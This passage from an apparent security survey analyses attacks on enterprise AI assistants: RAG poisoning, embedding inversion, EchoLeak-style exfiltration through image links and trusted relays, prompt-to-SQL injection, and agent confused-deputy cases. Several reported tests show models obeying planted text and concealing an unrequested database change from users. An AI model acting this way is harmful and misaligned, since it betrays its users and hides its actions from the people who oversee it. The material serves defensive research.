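Arceo and Narsing tested this with 300 synthetic documents divided among three tenants (customers or departments that share one system). They made 300 attempts to retrieve another tenant's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of the attempts returned at least one forbidden passage, and with a check none did. The high rate is unsurprising because a similarity search returns the closest match regardless of who owns it. The experiment did not measure how many companies omit the check.

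Their prompt injection test is more informative. They sent 90 questions meant to make the assistant ignore its restrictions, for example by impersonating someone with a special role. Between 62% and 80% of the questions retrieved another tenant's data without the check, and none did with it. The check runs outside the model, so nothing in the question can change its result. But it works only if the ownership labels are correct, which Arceo and Narsing assume.

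Using a language model as the permission check is much less reliable. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this and reached 85% accuracy, so about one decision in seven was wrong. The paper describes the method as not yet ready for use.

### Before the search, after it, or separate indexes?

Filtering after the search is the easiest to add to an existing system. The search ranks every passage in the index, and the program discards those the user may not open. But it may end up discarding nearly everything. Suppose an index holds 50,000 passages and a clerk may read 500 of them. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure this with an inflation factor:

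λ = ⌈passages in the index ÷ passages in it that the user's role may read⌉

For the clerk, λ is 100, so the search must consider about 100 times as many candidates to find the same number of usable ones. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the program fetched only five times as many passages as it needed. It found everything it should have in an index of 100 passages, but only 0.2% of what it should have in an index of 50,000. No forbidden passage got through, but an assistant that missed this much would be almost useless.

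Filtering late can also leak information indirectly. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows how to reconstruct hidden records from PostgreSQL, a common database, by timing its replies. PostgreSQL sometimes finds matching rows before checking permissions because this is faster. A query that matches a hidden row then takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, even though both return an empty result. An attacker can test whether any salary lies in the upper half of a range, then keep halving the range. About twenty such queries can find one value among a million. The attacker then combines conditions to work out which values belong to the same record.

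Espiritu and Cash also recovered words from hidden documents in two text-search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, whose relevance scores depend partly on documents the user cannot see. They did not test vector search. The danger is probably smaller in AI assistants, because most of their users cannot write their own database queries or time them precisely.

Filtering before or during the search avoids the shortage of results, since forbidden passages never take up places in the ranking, but it is harder to build. Many vector indexes link each passage to its neighbours, and the search follows these links. If it skips the forbidden passages, it can lose its path to the permitted ones. Han and colleagues explain that some systems add extra links for this reason. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that support such filters. They found that permission checks added about 19 milliseconds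 in total to each search, far less than the seconds a model takes to answer.

Having the database apply the filter is also safer than leaving it to each application. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), a bug in an application's filter leaked data in 2 of 1,000 queries, while a filter inside the database leaked none.

Separate indexes give the strongest protection, because a search cannot return, or be slowed by, passages that are not in its index. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites OWASP's warning that a shared vector index can leak when its contents have different access restrictions, and suggests a partition for each tenant. This works well for customers who share nothing, but departments share a lot, and every shared passage needs a copy in each index. Han and colleagues give an example with three roles in which this copying increases storage by half. They recommend separate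 indexes for people who may see only a small part of the collection, and a shared index with a filter for those who may see most of it.

Giving each tenant a separate index also limits who can mislead the model, if each tenant can write only to its own. Filtering what users can read gives much less protection against this, because everyone may be allowed to read the attacker's document.

### Can an intruder turn embeddings back into text?

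An intruder can often recover much of a document's text from its embedding, a process called embedding inversion. Some companies still treat embeddings as a safe form of their documents because a list of a thousand numbers means nothing to a person.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests an attack in which the attacker has stolen some embeddings and can use the same embedding model as the company. The attacker embeds millions of public passages and trains a network to guess a text from its embedding. The attacker then embeds the network's guess for a stolen embedding and compares the two embeddings. A second network uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats up to five times. Training both networks against an OpenAI embedding model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, so a small group could carry out the attack.

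The table shows how often the method recovered a text exactly, ignoring capital letters and spaces at the ends.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (older, open) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The inexact guesses for prose were also close to the originals in meaning, although Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often they contained the right names or numbers. The health-related texts were prompts about medical topics, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. Every text was only 60–80 characters long, while a passage in a retrieval pipeline often has hundreds of words. The results show that embeddings are not anonymous, but they do not show how much of a long contract an intruder would recover. The best earlier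 result, from Morris and colleagues in 2023, was exact recovery of 92% of 32-token texts, under different conditions.

Newer methods need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs no training or leaked examples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. All the methods the paper compares still require either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings.

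A company can add random noise to its embeddings, but noise that hides the text also makes search worse. Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that this fails because an attacker can remove the secret number by rescaling every embedding to length one.

An intruder may not need inversion. A pipeline has to give the model text rather than embeddings, so many systems store each passage next to its embedding. Inversion matters most when a company stores the text elsewhere or sends only embeddings to an outside provider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that early versions of several vector databases had no login, and recommends protecting a vector store as carefully as the documents themselves.

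An attack on the embedding model can mislead searches instead of leaking data. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) describes a tampered model that gives any text containing a rare trigger word an embedding near a point the attacker chose. Malicious text can then appear in searches for something harmless. Protecting the vector store would not stop this attack, nor would replacing the embedding model stop inversion.

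### How does a planted document change an answer?

Poisoning a retrieval pipeline means adding text to its collection so that the model gives false answers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports the standard early experiment. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, and can add a few texts to the collection but cannot read the collection or use the model.

A planted text has to meet two conditions. The search must retrieve it, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. These can conflict. A text that just repeats the question would match it perfectly but would contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore join two parts:

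P = S ⊕ I

The text has two parts, S and I. S makes the whole text resemble the question, and I contains the false information. For example, to make an assistant give the wrong notice period for a supplier's contract, an attacker could write in I that a revised contract requires only ten days' notice, and fill S with the words an employee would probably use to ask.

With five planted texts per question, PoisonedRAG worked on 97% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, although the collection contained 2,681,468 genuine texts. The size of the collection offers little protection because the model reads only the few passages that match best. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. It proposes CorruptRAG,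 an attack that adds a false general claim so that related questions also get the wrong answer.

Both papers used public test collections, so their success rates may not apply to a company's documents. An internal collection may contain only one document about a particular supplier, which planted documents could easily outnumber. But a company usually knows which employee or outsider added a document, which is rarely true of text from the web.

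The planted text doesn't need to contain instructions, so a filter for prompt injection may miss it. Zou and colleagues also tried rewording the questions and rejecting text with unusual wording, but neither was enough. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting poisoning from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering. Companies that access a model through a provider usually can't see these. They have more control over who can add documents, and they can ask the assistant to show the source of each answer.

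### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, involved both a planted document and a data leak. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email, files and chats. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities in June as CVE-2025-32711.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains an attack in which an outsider sends an employee an email that the employee does not need to open. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for prompt injection, but the email never mentions an AI and reads like instructions to the employee.

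The email must then meet PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on several common workplace topics and repeated the instructions in each section. If the pipeline splits the email, at least one passage is likely to match whatever the employee asks about. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email for various topics.

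When the employee later asks a related question, Copilot puts the outsider's text in the same prompt as the company's own data. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt, and writes it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise one way of writing them. The browser then automatically tried to load the image.

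The browser could not load the image directly from the attacker's site because the site was not on the content security policy for Copilot's page, a list of sites from which the browser may load material. But the list included Microsoft Teams, which had a service that would fetch any web address given to it. The browser requested the image through Teams, which passed the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker. The email also contained an instruction for the model not to mention the email, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything.

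*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) matches each step to OWASP's separate lists of language-model risks and web risks. The table builds on this comparison but separates what the model did from what the surrounding software did.

| Step in the attack | What went wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past the classifier | The classifier did not detect the instructions | AI defence |
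| Copilot combines the email with internal data | An outsider's text and private data share one prompt | Access control and AI design |
| The model follows the email | The model treats text it should only read as an instruction | Model |
| The image address stays in the answer | The link filter covers only some ways of writing a link | Web |
| The browser loads the image | Nothing: this is normal behaviour | None |
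| Teams forwards the request | A trusted service fetches addresses for anyone | Web (server-side request forgery) |

EchoLeak needed faults in both the infrastructure and the model, so it is strong evidence that attacks can cross between them. Fixing only the Teams service would have closed this route for the data, but an outsider could still have changed Copilot's answers. This attack also could not have used the Teams flaw to steal anything if the model had ignored the email, though the flaw would have remained.

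EchoLeak also supports the overlap claim, though only at the point where Copilot combined the email with internal data. Keeping outside email out of any prompt that contains private data would have prevented both the false instructions and the leak. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation, but it would make the assistant much less useful, because employees want it to compare a supplier's email with the company's own contract. In Ravia's account of the attack, Copilot is in effect a confused deputy.

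The case is weaker evidence on whether separate threat models would have missed the attack. Microsoft had defences on both sides, and each had a gap. The best candidate for an oversight is the list of permitted sites. Such lists are usually meant to keep hostile material off a page, and a reviewer with that purpose in mind would see little risk in allowing a Microsoft service. The risk grows once a model can write private data into the addresses the page loads. Microsoft's threat model from before 2025 would show whether anyone had considered this.

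EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed it affected no customers. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that worked in much the same way, except that the victim had to click a link. A researcher found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

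### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple explanation of why these attacks keep working. An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

Copilot could search the employee's files, read email from strangers, and produce answers that made a browser contact another site. An assistant that lacks any one of these three abilities is safe from this kind of theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

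Enterprise assistants have retrieval pipelines so that they can use private data, and outside text is hard to avoid because companies receive so much of it. The route by which data leaves the system is the easiest of the three to remove. Willison finds that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the particular route the attacker used. But there are many routes, including images, links and any tool that can contact another server, and disclosures in 2026 show how often researchers find another one.

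In June, the security company Varonis described SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. The attack began with a link that the victim had to click, not with a retrieved document. Text in the link's address went straight to Copilot as a prompt. The browser then loaded an image from Copilot's answer before Copilot had finished cleaning the answer, and Microsoft's Bing, a permitted site, forwarded the image request. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, an attacker could have taken emails, calendar entries and files.

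In September, Poireault (2026) reported a similar set of flaws in Salesforce's AI agents, called SalesBleed, in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. The attack used prompt injection to reach customer records and sent them out through DNS, the system that translates site names into network addresses. An attacker who controls the server that answers for a name can receive stolen data inside the name itself. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes another attack that needs no click, this time on the software company Atlassian's assistant. It worked even when an organisation had restricted web search.

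The team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, returned to Copilot the same year. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) presented three new attacks on 3 December, each starting with an email that the victim didn't have to read or click. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists three routes by which data could leave: an image address, a link in a saved file, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment supposed to block outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The image route passed through Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026).

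Cato knows of no customers who lost data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the repeated flaws support it. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks, a trusted Microsoft service carried the data out. A web engineer who knows nothing about language models could look for every permitted service that forwards requests.

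The trifecta covers data theft, but not every way an attacker can misuse an assistant. Even if the assistant can't send data out, an outsider's email can still change the answer an employee reads.

### Faults that only leak or only mislead

The theft of a vector store backup is an ordinary data breach and does not mislead the model. The thief can read the passages, or try to recover them from the embeddings, but cannot change the copy that the assistant uses, so the assistant's answers stay the same.

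A stranger who can read a live vector store with no password can often write to it as well. If the intruder only copies the data, the assistant is unaffected, but the company still has to check whether anything was changed. Attackers have already broken into a deployment of RAGFlow, an open-source retrieval system.

A false document can mislead the model without leaking anything. Suppose a company and its supplier agreed on ninety days' notice, but the supplier sends a revised contract with ten, and a clerk files it without reading it closely. An employee who asks the assistant about the notice period gets the wrong answer. The employee was allowed to read the contract, the text contained no instructions for the model, and no data left the company. Permission checks would not help, and the pipeline would get a perfect score on Arceo and Narsing's leakage test. The company would need someone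 to approve contracts before they enter the index, and a record of which version is in force.

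## Can text that passes through a model set off an ordinary web attack?

An attacker's text can pass through a language model and set off an ordinary web attack if another program acts on the model's output without the checks that untrusted input needs. In EchoLeak, that program was a browser, which loaded an image address from Copilot's answer. It could also be a database, a file parser or an internal server. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) calls these LLM-mediated web attacks.

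They describe eight variants, each named after an older attack. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery show the model's role most clearly.

### When the model writes the database command

Some assistants answer questions about a database by having the model write the SQL. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) were the first to study the attack this allows, which they named prompt-to-SQL injection. They built a job-listings site with a chatbot on LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. LangChain gave the model the user's question and a description of the tables, ran whatever SQL the model wrote, and had the model turn the results into an answer.

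The database runs the model's command, and nothing checks whether this user may run it. With LangChain's default instructions, a visitor could list every user or change someone's phone number just by asking the chatbot. Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt telling the model to only read data and to return only the current user's records. An attacker got around the first rule by including a made-up example in which the model had already broken it, and around the second by claiming to be another user. Both attacks worked on GPT-3.5 in all 30 attempts.

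The attacker doesn't have to use the chatbot. In one test, the attacker posted a job with instructions in its description. When another user asked about vacancies, the model read the description, changed a third person's email address in the database, and then answered the question without mentioning the change. This attack failed on GPT-4 and worked only partly on PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The other attacks on the restricted prompts worked on all five models that could run such a chatbot reliably.

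Parameterised queries are little help because the model writes the whole command, so there is no fixed command for a placeholder to go in. (At Lilli, callers could change only the field names.) Pedro and colleagues tried four other defences:

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A read-only database account for the chatbot | Changing or deleting data | Reading other users' records |
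| Software that rewrites each query to cover only the user's own rows | Reading other users' records | False answers from planted text |
| Loading the user's data into the prompt in advance | Queries for other users' records | Planted text; large amounts of data don't fit |
| A second model that inspects query results | Planted instructions it recognises | Planted instructions that fool it too |

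Together they stopped every attack in the study, but only the second model detected a job description that told the chatbot to say there were no vacancies. The database had nothing to block, because the query was legitimate and returned the right rows.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar tricks on newer models in 2026 without success, although they didn't attempt to improve the tricks.

### When the model writes part of a web page

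In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run a script in someone else's browser. The browser treats the script as part of the page, so the script can do what that person could do on the site. Websites prevent this by encoding text before displaying it, so that the browser shows any code in it as plain characters. The attack works when a site doesn't encode the model's replies.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a 2024 case involving the DeepSeek chatbot. The prompt contained a script encoded as a string of letters and digits, with an instruction to decode it and return only the result. DeepSeek's chat page treated the reply as part of the page, so the script ran with access to the user's login token. A filter checking the user's message for scripts would have found none, because the script was still encoded at that point.

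Someone who types such a prompt attacks only their own account. The attack reaches another person only if that person gives the assistant something containing the text, such as a document, or if the site saves the reply and shows it to them.

### When the model chooses an address

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chose. Companies often run internal services without passwords because outsiders can't connect to them. An assistant that can fetch web addresses is already inside that network, so it can reach those services. The attack works when the tool doesn't restrict which addresses it fetches and the internal service doesn't verify who sent the request.

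The same kind of tool can also send data out. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, asked an agent to summarise a web page whose hidden description contained an instruction to send a secret to an outside server. The agent sent the secret in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the user received a normal summary.

That rate would probably be lower for a good commercial assistant, since Lan and colleagues used one small open model and put the secret directly in its prompt. Their more useful finding is that defences in the prompt helped little, while a list of permitted sites and checks on redirects worked considerably better.

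The table covers the other five variants. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found documented cases of some, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and constructed the rest by analogy, including their request forgery example.

| Variant | Component that trusts the text | Missing check | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template injection | A template engine, which builds pages and can run code | The program should treat the reply as plain text, not as a template | Documented |
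| Command injection | A tool that runs operating-system commands | The tool should reject anything added to the permitted command | Documented |
| Broken object-level authorization | An order database | The program should confirm that the customer owns the order | Documented |
| XML external entities | A file parser that can follow references to other files | The parser should ignore such references | Constructed |
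| Cross-site request forgery | An assistant's long-term memory | The server should confirm that the user meant to send the request | Constructed |

In the order database case, a shop's chatbot gave other customers' email addresses and delivery details to anyone who supplied an order number, and the numbers were predictable. The attacker barely had to trick the model. An ordinary web form connected to the same database would have leaked the same data.

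Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude from cases like this that the model usually transmits a vulnerability rather than creating one. Singh and colleagues likewise call the model a conduit and criticise earlier surveys for treating it as the final target.

A model that only passes text along can still give outsiders a way to exploit a flaw in another tool. The command injection flaw was in a tool for managing Amazon cloud accounts, which developers often run on their own machines, where outsiders can't reach it. But an outsider could put instructions in a shared code file, and a developer's coding assistant could read the file and pass the extra command to the tool.

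### TicketOracle

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a small concert-ticket site with an AI assistant, to see how much the choice of model matters. The assistant has one tool, which fetches a web address and returns the contents. The site also has an administration service that can list and delete users. The service accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, and the assistant's tool runs on the same machine.

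The attacker can use the public chat and post reviews, knows that the assistant can fetch addresses, and can guess common ones. Four of the five scenarios are direct attacks through the chat:

- finding out which internal services are running
- reading users' personal details
- deleting a user or an event
- making a change when the service returns an empty reply, so that only the site's log confirms it

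In the fifth, the attacker plants instructions in a review, and the assistant reads them when someone else asks about the concert. Each attack ran ten times against each model. The direct attacks in the table used a plain system prompt. The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse any others.

| Model | Find services | Read user details | Delete | Change with empty reply | Planted review, plain prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
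|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct attacks succeeded 143 times out of 280, but the results varied widely by model. On the same website, all 40 attacks on Llama succeeded, while none succeeded against two other models. Attempts to delete data worked more often than attempts to read user details, succeeding in 50 of 70 cases compared with 37.

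The hardened prompt, which included a list for catching forbidden addresses, blocked every direct attack. The list was only text in the prompt, so the model still had to apply it. It therefore can't have caught forbidden addresses before the model could reason about them, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say it did. Llama stopped applying the list when the planted review claimed that the list had been extended.

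The hardened test also added the false notice about the list to the planted review, so we can't tell whether hardening the prompt contributed to Llama's rise from 6 to 10.

The ten attempts were made in sequence in a single conversation, so they weren't independent. Claude's refusals became shorter as the attempts went on, which suggests it was responding to the earlier exchanges. A model that has agreed once may also be more likely to agree again. A score of 10 out of 10 is therefore weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations.

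A purpose-built vulnerable application is a good way to show that a path exists from a chat box to an internal server, and to compare models under the same conditions. It can't show how common the problem is. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian deliberately left out the safeguards, and a real site might have several. They also gave the model the exact address to fetch, so they didn't test whether an attacker with only a vague idea of the internal network could succeed. The tests date from April 2026, so the scores don't cover newer models.

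### Do combined attacks evade both kinds of defence?

In *Prompt Injection 2.0*, McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) make the stronger claim that hybrid attacks, which combine prompt injection with older web attacks, can systematically evade traditional security controls. They argue that neither web security tools nor AI defences alone can deal with these attacks.

Very little of this was measured. According to the paper's abstract, benchmarks show that web firewalls, script filters and request-forgery tokens fail against such attacks, but the paper reports no tests of these defenses. It gives examples instead, including the DeepSeek case and prompt-to-SQL injection. Its main performance figures are for CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. An agent completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. These figures measure how useful the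 agent remains, not how often hybrid attacks succeed. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that there are few studies of how often such attacks succeed in practice.

Their explanation that content security policies trust AI-generated content is also doubtful, because a browser applies such a policy regardless of who wrote the page. A strict policy would block a forbidden script from a model just as it would block one from a person. The DeepSeek attack shows that one site failed to protect its users, but it doesn't show that the standard protection doesn't work. All three authors work for Preamble, a company with a patent on defences against prompt injection.

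There is better evidence for the weaker claim that a combined attack can defeat both kinds of defence in a real product, since EchoLeak got past both Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and its web protections. Showing that such attacks do so systematically would require testing them against systems with both kinds of defence properly configured.

### Speaking to the assistant as the victim

An attack can also start with a web flaw and use it to control the assistant. In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw called ShadowPrompt in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The extension can read pages and act on websites for its user. Koi Security, which found the flaw, says the extension had more than 3 million users.

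The Claude browser extension accepted prompts from any web address ending in claude.ai. One such address hosted a CAPTCHA (a test that a visitor is human) from an outside supplier, and an old version with a cross-site scripting flaw was still online. A malicious website could load that version in an invisible frame and run a script there to send Claude a prompt, which Claude received as a request from the user. Koi Security says an attacker could have read the victim's files or sent emails in the victim's name, without the victim clicking on anything.

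Training a model to distrust instructions in web pages would do little against this attack, because the prompt didn't arrive as part of a web page. Both repairs were ordinary web security measures. Anthropic made the extension accept prompts only from the exact address of its own site, and the supplier later fixed the CAPTCHA.

BodySnatcher, a flaw AppOmni found in the business software ServiceNow, is a more direct example for companies (Security Boulevard, *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps*, January 2026). ServiceNow had given every customer's system the same secret for connecting outside chatbots to its AI agents. Anyone who knew the secret could pose as any user by supplying that person's email address, without a password or second login step.

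According to AppOmni, this alone allowed little more than sending a misleading message to a company's support staff. The damage came from an AI agent that could create records in any table. An attacker posing as an administrator could have the agent create an account with full administrator rights.

The agent asked for confirmation before each step. The attacker couldn't see the question, but could wait about ten seconds and then tell the agent to proceed. Asking a person to approve risky actions is a common safeguard for AI agents, but it depends on verifying who is answering, so the login flaw defeated this safeguard too. ServiceNow fixed the problem within a week by changing the secret and removing the agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported that nobody was known to have exploited it.

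A stolen session can have the same effect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. If a user clicked a malicious link, the control page sent the user's access token to the attacker. The attacker could then connect to the agent, change the settings that limited its tools, and run commands on the user's computer.

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, measured how much a web flaw of this general kind can weaken a model's defences. They studied 17 chatbot plugins used by more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send back the conversation history with each new message and didn't check whether the visitor had altered it. A visitor could therefore add a false system message, which models are trained to give more authority than a user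 message. The forged history made attacks three to eight times as likely to succeed.

In these attacks the visitor impersonates the site's operator rather than another user, and often gains only something minor, such as free use of the chatbot to write code. But they show that a defence inside the model can depend on an ordinary integrity check outside it. An AI team that tested the model with genuine system messages would overestimate the website's safety.

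The request forgery variant in the earlier table also starts on the web side. A malicious page makes the victim's browser save a false entry in the assistant's memory, such as an attacker's account number under the name of a trusted institution. The attack takes effect only when the victim asks for payment details, perhaps weeks later. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian didn't test this attack.

### Which old repairs still work?

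Most of the usual fixes for web attacks still work once developers treat the model's output as untrusted input. For example, a program that looks up orders can limit its search to the logged-in customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies.

Parameterised queries still work if the model only fills in values, such as a city or a date, in a command that a developer wrote. If the model has to write whole commands, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only account, a list of permitted tables, and software that inspects the command's structure before it runs.

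To prevent request forgery, they recommend having the model supply only an event's identifier and letting the application build the address. This would have stopped every attack in the table on TicketOracle's administration service, even with Llama. They also recommend blocking outbound requests to internal addresses by default and requiring a login for administration services. A planted review could still make the assistant give false information about a concert, because that requires no forbidden request.

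### Authorised, well-formed and harmful

The hardest cases to prevent are those in which the assistant makes a correctly written request that it has permission to make. These are confused deputy attacks, which are older than the web. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition. U is a user, D is the deputy, and (o, r) is the right to do r to an object o:

(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

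The attack occurs when someone asks a program to do something that only the program has the right to do, and the program does it. In the classic example, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to the system directory that holds a company's billing records. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its debugging output there under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the records. In TicketOracle, the assistant has the right to delete a user, which the visitor lacks.

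An obvious fix is to check the user's permissions instead of the assistant's, as a safe document search does. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that can open the salary database but should refuse to do so for an employee who lacks access.

This repair can fail when the instruction comes from a document. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) works through a case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

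1. One message contains an instruction to make a payment.
2. The assistant passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on that the user had authorised it only to read.
3. The finance agent calls the payment system with valid credentials.
4. The payment system checks the credentials and pays.

Suppose the user works in accounts and is allowed to make payments. A check on the user's rights would then approve this payment. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The person who wrote the message has no right to make the payment, but the payment system has no record of that person's involvement.

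Least privilege would stop this payment, because summarising invoices requires only read permission. But if the user asks the assistant to pay the invoices, the assistant needs the same permission that the attacker wants to misuse.

The next defence is to check the details of each request. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for AI agents. All three let developers limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a call is allowed with the specific values it contains. If an agent is allowed to update the account that receives a shop's earnings, the software will accept an attacker's account number as long as the format is right.

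Mellafe Zuvic also reports that when planted text presented unauthorised calls as part of the task, 12 cheaper models tried to make them about 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 leading models. Companies that use cheaper models for routine work may therefore need these checks most.

Mellafe Zuvic's tool, ScopeGate, compares each call with rules that the model can't change. It checks the tool, the permitted values (such as verified account numbers) and the maximum amount. It also requires a key that prevents repeated payments, and refuses anything the rules don't cover. In the developer's own tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. The approach is sound, because planted text can change what the model requests but not the list of verified accounts.

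Even so, some harmful requests would pass. Suppose a customer's email contains a false story about a damaged delivery, and the assistant refunds £200. The refund meets every rule because the customer is real, the account is verified, and the amount is below the limit, but the reason for it is false. A human clerk might make the same mistake, so companies require a second person to approve large payments. They can do the same for an assistant, provided the attacker can't use the approval channel, as was possible in BodySnatcher. Having someone check every small refund would remove much of the point of the assistant, so a company may have to accept some losses and watch for unusual patterns.

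## What do recorded attacks on enterprise AI systems go after?

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, including the test of Lilli, to find out what was possible. Hostile attackers have other aims, and what they take gives some idea of which parts of an enterprise AI system are worth attacking.

In the cases recorded in 2026, attackers mostly wanted credentials, computing power and text. Very few are known to have changed how a company's model behaved. Attackers may have little interest in controlling models, or victims may rarely notice when they do. Some evidence supports both explanations.

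### Gateways

Attackers targeted LiteLLM, the gateway software described earlier, in more of these cases than any other product. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* says part of the attraction is that a LiteLLM server may have access to a company's cloud account and internal tools as well as model keys.

Attackers targeted a LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42208, about 36 hours after its advisory appeared in a public index. The flaw is an SQL injection, like Lilli's, and LiteLLM's database usually holds model settings and keys. A company that installed security updates weekly could easily have patched it too late.

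A second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let attackers run commands on the gateway itself. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An administrator can test a new tool's settings before saving them, and the test runs whatever command the settings contain without checking it. The test page required a login, but a flaw in Starlette, a web library, let attackers skip it on some servers. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Wiz, outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the two flaws.

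Microsoft investigated an intrusion into a LiteLLM gateway that probably began this way. The attacker's code did the following:

1. It read the gateway's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and often include passwords. It sent anything that looked like a key or password to an outside server.
2. It downloaded a program disguised as a normal part of Linux.
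3. It removed other intruders' mining software and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency.
4. It logged in to the gateway's database with a stolen connection string and copied the model settings and the keys issued to teams.
5. It added a login key of its own so that the attacker could return.

Microsoft's second case involved RAGFlow, an open-source retrieval system. The attacker first made the server fetch an outside web address, apparently as a probe, and ran code on the server several days later. Microsoft is confident that the attacker got in through the exposed application, but not about which flaw they used. The attacker then changed RAGFlow's start-up code to send them a copy of any model provider key that someone entered. If the copying failed, RAGFlow kept running and showed no error.

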